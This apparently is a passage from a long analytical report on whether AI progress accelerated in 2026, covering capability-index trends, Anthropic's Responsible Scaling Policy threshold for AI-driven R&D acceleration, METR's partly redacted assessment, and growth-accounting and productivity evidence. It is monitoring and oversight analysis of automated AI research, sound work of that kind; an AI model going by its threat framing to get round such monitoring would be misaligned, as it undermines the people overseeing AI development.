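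The indexes differ mostly because they compare Mythos Preview with different sets of models. Anthropic's plot shows only Anthropic's models, which had been behind the frontier. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the frontier trend in February. If Mythos Preview was at 161, it was about 1.5 points above the trend in April. At that score, Anthropic had gained 6 points in two months. More than 2 of those points matched the rise in the trend, about 2 closed the gap, and about 1.5 put Anthropic above the trend. So Anthropic had improved unusually fast, while the frontier as a whole had moved only slightly above its trend.

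Todd suspects that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of the ECI depends more on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding by agents matters more for automating AI research. A company's index could also show a feedback loop in AI research earlier. Such a loop would begin inside one company, and an index of the whole frontier would not show it until that company had overtaken its rivals. But a company's index could also rise because the company was catching up with its rivals, and the index alone can't show which is happening.

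*How good is Mythos?* dated Mythos Preview by its announcement but every other model by its general release. Other companies also have models weeks or months before releasing them, so this makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it would if every model were dated the same way.

Mythos Preview attracted most attention in computer security, where analysts disagreed more. *How good is Mythos?* combined several security tests and found it less than a month ahead of the trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits software flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead. A model can therefore make a large jump in one skill that barely shows up in a general index.

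Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, scored 161.7, 1.6 points above the trend. Claude Fable 5 followed in June, half a point above. Neither gap was unusual, and no model set a record for the rest of the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, were about 2 points below the trend. On the AECI, Claude Opus 4.7 had returned to the old trend only nine days after Mythos Preview, though it may have belonged to a smaller class of model.

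By the end of August, the public data favoured a one-off jump, or simply a good model from a company that had been behind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had also considered an outlier more likely, but it worked out what a lasting acceleration might mean. If time horizons began to double every month, models would handle tasks of more than five working years by the end of 2026. METR's November figure, about one working week, is far below that.

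### The readings of autumn 2026

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the pace since early 2024 at 15.5 ECI points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. The September 2026 figure of 14 points covers a slightly different period but is within that interval. Through the summer of 2026, the public frontier was still improving at about the pace it had reached in 2024.

The next records were higher than that trend predicted. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had an ECI score of 169 as of November. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 on 9 November, and Epoch AI reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The September trend line, extended to 9 November, gives 167.9, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, and its score was at the upper edge of the range expected from steady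 progress.

How alarming this is depends partly on a revision to GPT-6 Astra's score, which Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI first gave as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Three points on the index are worth about ten weeks of progress. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia, a website that republishes the data, notes that older scores can shift by a few points. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data of late 2025, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead by September 2026.

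The extra 3 points could reflect better information about GPT-6 Astra alone, or a change that raised the scores of all the newest models. To show how much this matters, the table applies the running-sum rule from the previous section to the models that set or equalled a record, with the September line as a fixed baseline and a scatter of 3 points. The right-hand columns subtract the increase from the revision, on the assumption that it was the same for all three models.

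| Model | Trend | Published score | Running sum | Score less 3 points | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 165.3 | 169 | 0.7 | 166 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 167.9 | 174 | 2.3 | 171 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 168.2 | about 174 | 3.7 | about 171 | 1.0 |

With the published scores, the sum passes the sensitive threshold of 2 at Fable 5.2 and the stricter threshold of 3.5 at GPT-6.2 Astra, but without the 3 points it passes neither. Before raising an alarm, a monitor should therefore recalculate the trend line from the same version of the index as the new scores.

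GPT-6 Astra did less well on other measures. Jaeho Lee found that it set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks in the index but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 61 on another composite index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1, so that index had no new record in September.

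The uncertainty also grows as models approach the maximum score on a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles. As more tests reach this point, the highest index scores depend increasingly on the few benchmarks that remain difficult.

Robotics provides some evidence of acceleration outside mathematics and code. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the relative ability of the best robot-control system rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold over the preceding year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about ten times the earlier pace. Playground attributes the rise to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But general-purpose language models have only just overtaken systems designed for robots, so much of the rise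 may be a jump from switching to a different kind of system.

The autumn scores show that the public frontier rose quickly, probably by more than the old trend predicted. They aren't enough to establish a new pace, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out almost together and so provide little more information about the slope than a single model would. If the scores jumped once and the pace is still 14 points a year, the record should be about 181 in May 2027. If the pace has doubled, the record should be about 188, and the difference would be detectable even with the index's present margin of error.

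## The acceleration measured inside Anthropic in 2026

The public benchmark scores from autumn 2026 were not enough to determine whether AI progress had sped up. Anthropic also had private figures, including scores for unreleased models, and it let METR examine them. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. Four months earlier, Anthropic had promised to recognise a twofold speedup as a dramatic acceleration.

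### The threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for managing the dangers of its models. The version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra summarises as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
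2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI R&D automation, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition is demanding. Progress at the public frontier had already roughly doubled in pace in 2024, so a company that doubled its pace again from its 2025 level would be improving far faster than anyone had in 2023. The second condition is lenient, because Anthropic needs only a plausible link to AI, not proof of one.

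Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the threshold among the changes since the company's previous report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. A threshold based on the pace of progress covers that possibility.

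Anthropic was already monitoring internally for signs of acceleration in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions this monitoring among the non-public evidence that the February report relied on.

### What Anthropic disclosed over the summer

Outside testing gave little hint of a change. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but METR could not put an upper limit on its ability and thought the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. A small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. A single model can be on trend even if the trend has recently become steeper, so one round of testing reveals little about the pace, and these results don't contradict what METR found in the autumn.

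The same month, Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, but it thought the increase indicated an acceleration.

Anthropic was more specific in its August report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

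*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR could read, which was less reassuring. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

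The public wording described the central estimate accurately, but readers could not tell from it whether the speed-up was 1.3 or 1.97, and only the higher figure would have suggested that the threshold was close. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but it did not publish its review of the August report until November, so for almost three months the public had only Anthropic's wording to rely on.

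### METR's estimate

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

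The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

Anthropic's April calculation, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, had already given almost the same two paces, but from only a few recent models. The slope stayed where it was after six months of further models. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, those later models would have pulled the slope back down, so the newer result is much stronger evidence of a sustained acceleration than the April calculation was.

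The confidence interval covers statistical error for one set of analytical choices. When METR varied those choices, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the result depends partly on judgement about which choices are sensible. METR also drew on the evidence it could not publish to reach its overall conclusion of "around twice", and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

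Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the company's past progress look slower than it was and the 1.9 estimate too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with rivals understates Anthropic's progress and 1.4 is too low. If the recent pace is 29 points a year in both calculations, a ratio of 1.4 implies an earlier pace of about 21 points a year, compared with 15 for a ratio of 1.9.

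Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the change. If the company was about 2 points below the public trend in October 2025, as it was in February 2026, closing the gap would explain about 2 of the roughly 14 extra points it gained over the following year.

Ho and colleagues' detector requires a full doubling, so neither ratio would have set it off. It also narrowly missed the speed-up of 2024, which means it fails to flag either of the two best-documented accelerations.

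### What the unreleased models add

At the end of the summer, the most likely explanation seemed to be a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's released models fit this explanation. The unreleased models do not, because their scores keep climbing too steeply. Adding them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, to about 1.9.

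In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a sceptical reader, redrew METR's graph in several ways, including one version without trend lines, one with released models only and one with only Anthropic's largest models. dprkay agrees that a jump alone no longer fits the data, but finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The table compares the three explanations, taking 15.3 points a year as the old pace.

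| Explanation | Released models only | With unreleased models | Pace after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump, then the old pace | Fits | Does not fit | 15 points a year |
| A jump, then a faster pace | Fits | Fits | 25 points a year |
| A faster pace from October 2025 | Fits | Fits | 29 points a year |

The two remaining explanations both put Anthropic's pace far above the old one, and the 4-point difference between them over a year would be hard to measure. They differ more on whether Anthropic has met its threshold of two, since 1.63 is clearly below it.

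The unreleased models provide less new information than one might expect from their number. dprkay noticed that two of the anonymous models in the graph, "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", have the same dates as released models and scores within 1.7 points of them, a gap of about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, an unusually good training run would raise both scores in a pair, so the two should not count as independent observations. The case against a mere jump would then depend mostly on the newest models, which outsiders know least about.

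In the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cited leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model, and suggested that the acceleration might have come from Anthropic using more computing power than its trend implied. If so, progress would slow again once computing power returned to trend. METR reviewed Anthropic's figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

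### How much of it METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. The 80% estimate therefore deserves less weight than the 1.9-fold acceleration, which at least comes from a series of measurements.

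According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

The true acceleration could be larger than METR's estimate if automation is closer than it appears. It could be smaller if factors other than AI matter more, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look fast. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest and most important scores are among the least certain.

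METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that performance on real work improves more slowly than benchmark scores. This objection could also apply to Anthropic, which has published no comparable data series.

The result is slightly more credible because the researchers don't seem to have set out to confirm a dramatic story. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

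Some facts about the process count the other way. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited the team in.

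### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster.

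According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates would show whether better methods account for the faster scores, and details of the bottlenecks would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot examine how METR reached that view.

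Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of which training methods had improved, and by how much, would help competitors, and if it helped them move faster, it could worsen the problem METR was there to assess. But the redactions removed the evidence that would best support or undermine the central claim. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

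Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the private case is stronger than the public one. That is probably true of METR's confidence, since METR saw everything and still settled on a factor of about two. But full publication might not end the argument, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa also describes the main conclusion as the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so not everyone who saw the evidence agreed.

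Anthropic had also agreed to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but it stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly. METR's team was then a month into its work. Mowshowitz reports that later in September Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

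In early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra reports that the company stated in its S-1, the disclosure document US law requires before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment appeared the same week, and after reading it alongside the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

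The estimates are too close to 2 to establish whether Anthropic has reached that ratio. If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a range of probable values, with the upper side more spread out than the lower, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is about 40%. It would be lower using the all-developer figure of 1.4. The disagreement over whether Anthropic has reached a ratio of 2 is therefore partly about how to treat an estimate so close to the threshold.

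Under the policy, Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the *fastest* rate it sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the average over nineteen months. A faster stretch within those months would make a doubling harder to reach. But the company only has to "expect" a doubling, and an organisation that thinks its pace may imminently reach double the earlier rate, and sees no clear obstacle, comes close to expecting it.

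People can also disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and shortens its forecasts as a result. AI would contribute about that much if the overall pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. If AI alone had to double the pace, Anthropic would still be short of the threshold. But in Cotra's summary, only the overall pace has to double, with AI as a plausible cause, so METR's guess would be enough.

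A threshold meant to give early warning should not depend on whether the best estimate is 1.9 or 2.0. Anthropic could avoid this problem by stating in advance how likely a doubling must be before it counts the threshold as met. If the required probability were 25%, for instance, METR's published estimate would have been enough to decide whether the threshold was met, provided Anthropic accepted METR's choice of baseline.

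### Who knew, and when

The evidence reached different people at very different times. The table counts the months from October 2025, when METR's faster trend begins.

| Date | Source of the judgement | Judgement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic, in public | 1.86 or 4.28 times the old pace, depending on the breakpoint; unclear whether it would last | 6 |
| June 2026 | METR, with limited access | Mythos 5 roughly on trend | 8 |
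| August 2026 | Anthropic, in private | Just below 2, plausibly above | 10 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, in public | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, in public | At least 1.5 | 11 |
| October 2026 | METR, with extensive access | About 2 | 12 |
| November 2026 | METR, in public | About 2, with most of the best evidence redacted | 13 |

Anthropic had an estimate close to a doubling after ten months, which was not especially slow. With data as noisy as the public index, a careful detector could have needed about a year to flag a doubling. Better statistics might have saved a month or two.

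Disclosure caused a longer delay. Governments and the public learned in November what Anthropic had considered plausible in August, and the company could have closed most of that three-month gap by publishing the central estimate from its private report. No public benchmark can shorten this kind of observation lag, which arose because the important data and a reasonable interpretation of them were inside the company, not because measurement was difficult.

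The table may make the warning look later than it was. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, but METR thinks factors other than AI contributed at first. If AI became the main cause only in the spring of 2026, Anthropic recognised an AI-driven acceleration within a few months, and the public did within about half a year. Outsiders can't tell when AI became the main cause, because the evidence they lack includes METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

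They also can't recalculate the AECI, because most of its benchmarks are internal and METR's graph hides the identities of the unreleased models. But they can roughly test its main result against Epoch AI's public index, on which the score of Anthropic's best model rose from about 155 in February 2026 to 174 on 9 November. That is about 25 points a year, or 21 if recent revisions to the index account for 3 of the points, well above the public trend of 14 points a year. The calculation depends on only two models, and the second belongs to a newer line than the first, so it can't distinguish a jump from a lasting change. But it suggests that Anthropic's fast progress is unlikely to be merely an artefact of its private tests.

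Nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of the pace at OpenAI or Google. The all-developer ratio of 1.4 may mean that those companies have sped up less than Anthropic, or that they have unreleased models whose scores would raise the ratio.

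## Finding the cause of an acceleration

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but how long the faster pace will last depends largely on its cause. Extra computing power speeds up progress only while companies can keep adding it faster than before, and a new training method may reach its limits. AI R&D automation could keep speeding up progress, because better AI can do more of the research that improves AI.

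A forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, illustrates how a speed-up can fade. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. If a company's training compute triples in a year while reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 10%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold. Once that share passes half, the compute for reinforcement learning can't double again unless the total grows. By November 2026 this slowdown had not appeared in METR's data.

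Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, which is possible because other organisations still hold much of the supply. Within a few years, the leading companies may hold so much of it that their compute can grow only about as fast as the world produces new chips.

### The sources of progress

Economists use growth accounting to divide economic growth among its causes, and AI researchers apply the same method to AI progress. A model's capability depends on its training compute, $C$, and on algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which is how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute. Since $E=C\times A$, the growth rates add up:

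$$g_E=g_C+g_A.$$

The calculations below assume that a capability index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so that $g_E$ corresponds to the pace.

Efficiency improves because researchers have ideas and test them. Testing takes experiment compute, which is separate from the compute for training the final model. A simple formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, combines research labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$:

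$$g_A\propto L^{a}K^{1-a}.$$

The exponent $a$ is the weight of labour. At 0.5, labour and compute matter equally.

Each possible cause of an acceleration enters these equations at a different place and should leave different traces.

| Cause | What a monitor would expect to see | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Larger training runs than the old trend implies, with efficiency improving as before | Falls back when compute growth slows |
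| A new training method | A rise in efficiency that rivals soon copy, with researchers working no faster | Falls back once companies have fully exploited the method |
| More staff or experiment compute | Payrolls or research clusters growing faster than before, followed by efficiency | Stays high while the extra growth continues |
| AI R&D automation | Researchers getting more done, followed by more efficiency than staff and compute can explain | May keep rising |

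### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra used this kind of accounting to work out what a doubled pace at Anthropic implies, assuming training compute stayed on its old trend and AI caused the change.

Efficiency accounts for only part of AI progress, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to efficiency and one third to training compute. Efficiency would then have to improve 2.5 times as fast, because $\tfrac13+\tfrac23\times2.5=2$. If efficiency accounted for only half of progress, it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra also starts from a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and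 AI's part in it are uncertain.

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on trend, labour has to grow by the square of the change in efficiency. For efficiency to change by a factor of 2 to 3, labour would have to grow by a factor of 4 to 9.

Diminishing returns raise the figure further, because AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months the figure would be a factor of about ten. This means every researcher would think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast, which would be worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

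Diminishing returns raise the figure more the longer AI has been the main cause. Suppose research inputs had to double every year to maintain the old pace, and efficiency now improves 2.5 times as fast. Inputs then have to grow by a factor of $2^{2.5}$, or 5.7, each year. Ordinary hiring and chip purchases supply a factor of 2, so AI has to supply the remaining 2.8. Since research input grows only with the square root of labour, AI's speed-up of researchers has to grow eightfold a year. Starting from 6.25, it would reach about ten after three months and 50 after a year. If AI had caused the whole acceleration since October 2025, its effect on researchers should by now be far greater than anyone at Anthropic has reported. That supports METR's view that other factors mattered more at first.

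The weight of labour matters even more. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The next table shows how much faster researchers would have to work, before accounting for diminishing returns.

| Change in the pace of efficiency | Labour weight 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9 | 39 |

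If experiment compute matters most, researchers would have to work at least 21 times as fast to double the overall pace, and a sceptic could reasonably reply that AI can't yet have achieved this. A smaller acceleration would require a much smaller speed-up. At METR's all-developer ratio of 1.4, efficiency would have to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which would require researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast if their work and experiment compute have equal weights.

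The Cobb–Douglas formula may also have the wrong form. It assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce compute if they speed up enough. In an alternative formula, where labour and compute have equal weights and are half as substitutable, labour alone can at most double the pace of efficiency gains, however fast people work. Greenblatt thinks Cobb–Douglas is closer to the truth for increases of up to about thirtyfold. If it isn't, a doubling of the overall pace would mean that experiment compute or something else had also increased.

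### Whether experiment compute grew too

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute probably increased, because if AI lets researchers try several times as many ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them several times as much compute for testing. Brinsa reports an account from METR's interviews which suggests that the demand for more testing is real. According to one Anthropic researcher, coding up a single idea once cost one or two days of work, so some ideas never got tested. With AI's help, the staff now test many more of them.

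When labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, efficiency progress speeds up by that factor. Researchers would then have to work only 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, instead of about six times. With Greenblatt's weights, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

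Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, describes a weak point that Tadepalli concedes. The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs Anthropic about the same, but the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

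The split also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made the extra compute worth having, neither increase would have happened without AI, so AI deserves credit for both. Tadepalli's division is still useful for judging whether AI progress can speed itself up, because a better model doesn't by itself supply more chips. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how fast its experiment compute has grown.

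### Trials with programmers

These calculations show how much faster researchers would have to work, and several kinds of evidence help estimate how much faster they are actually working. The most rigorous kind is the randomised trial, and METR (2026) describes two with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the programmers recorded how long each task took.

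In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), though they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The other 47 took 4% less time, and their confidence interval also included no effect.

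METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they weren't willing to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others had trouble reporting their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was running.

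This bias grows as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out. A monitor who repeated the trial every six months would therefore underestimate an acceleration by more each time. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Neither design would measure how much researchers inside an AI company gain from AI, since their work and tools differ from those of open-source programmers.

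Records of ordinary work are easier to study. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. The method leaves out work that people do without Claude Code, and it counts tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

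### Staff surveys

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Brinsa reports that in October, staff gave an average estimate of about 12 times for the best internal model in informal Slack emoji polls.

Cotra notes that 12 is surprisingly close to the calculated figure of 10. The match is weak support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the calculation could easily have given 5 or 20. The rise from 4 to 12 can't be read as a trend, because the questions and respondents were different.

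Greenblatt's main complaint about the March poll is that outsiders don't know what "four times" meant. It could mean that each person effectively works four times as fast at everything, that AI is as useful as a fourfold increase in staff, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. These differ greatly in value. People may have done much of last week's work only because AI made it easier. In April, Greenblatt guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff effectively about 1.55 times as fast.

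Even if analysts agreed on how much faster researchers were working, they would still disagree about the effect on the overall pace of progress. Greenblatt calculates that the pace would double if researchers worked about 5.3 times as fast, and estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require a factor of about eight. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the effect it was observing, which implies a factor of about 40. One analyst could therefore treat a survey result as a warning while another concludes from the same result that the pace is still far from doubling.

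More careful questions help. In May 2026, METR (2026) published the design of a larger survey that asks separately about speed and about value, as the respondent's team or leadership would judge it. According to a summary by clawdbytes (2026), the median gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, compared with 1.3 times in value a year earlier. This gap would be expected if people use AI partly for extra work of modest value. METR also gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Asking the same well-defined question every quarter would do more to help detect an acceleration than removing every bias from the answers.

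### Merged code

The eightfold increase in code per engineer comes from a continuous record of the code Anthropic's staff merge into the company's software. Anthropic thinks the increase overstates the gain in productivity. It says the amount stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

Coding is only part of research. Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time on it, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8, times as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree on this point.

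Kwa's answer hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9. If coding can't replace other work, researchers move their time to other tasks once coding gets faster, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding enormously to produce eight times the code. If it can, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour explains the same output. This stability is partly luck, because the answer varies least when output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold growth here.

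Other assumptions matter more. The factor is 1.9 if coding used to take up 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took up 70%. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and allowing for this gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, tasks done with AI took between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, and correcting for a middle value lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. People at METR, for example, now generate dependency diagrams and web interfaces that they would never have written by hand.

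Kwa also gives Anthropic's figures for the preceding two quarters. The table uses Greenblatt's weights to convert them into an overall pace, assuming experiment compute stayed on its old trend and not correcting for longer or less useful code.

| Quarter | Merged code | Researchers' speed | Pace of efficiency | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
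| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Coding help can therefore explain only a small part of the faster trend that METR dates from October 2025. By the spring, it could explain about half of a doubling in pace. It could explain all of the doubling if experiment compute had grown as much as researchers' speed, since the overall pace would then be about 2.2 times the old one. AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out, could also explain the rest.

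An increase in merged code doesn't prove that a feedback loop exists, because a model that improved only through extra training compute would also make engineers more productive. A monitor has to see that the extra work is speeding up efficiency gains before concluding that AI is driving the trend.

### Automated tasks, headcount and efficiency

OpenAI's reports on its agents' success rates by task length measure how much research AI can do alone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. This share is easy to understand but hard to convert into speed. If AI did half of the work and needed no supervision, research could go at most twice as fast. At 90%, the limit would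 be ten times as fast, but people also have to give instructions and check the results, which reduces the gain. The automated work may also be the less valuable part. In April, Anthropic wrote that its gains were mostly in engineering and less in research judgement.

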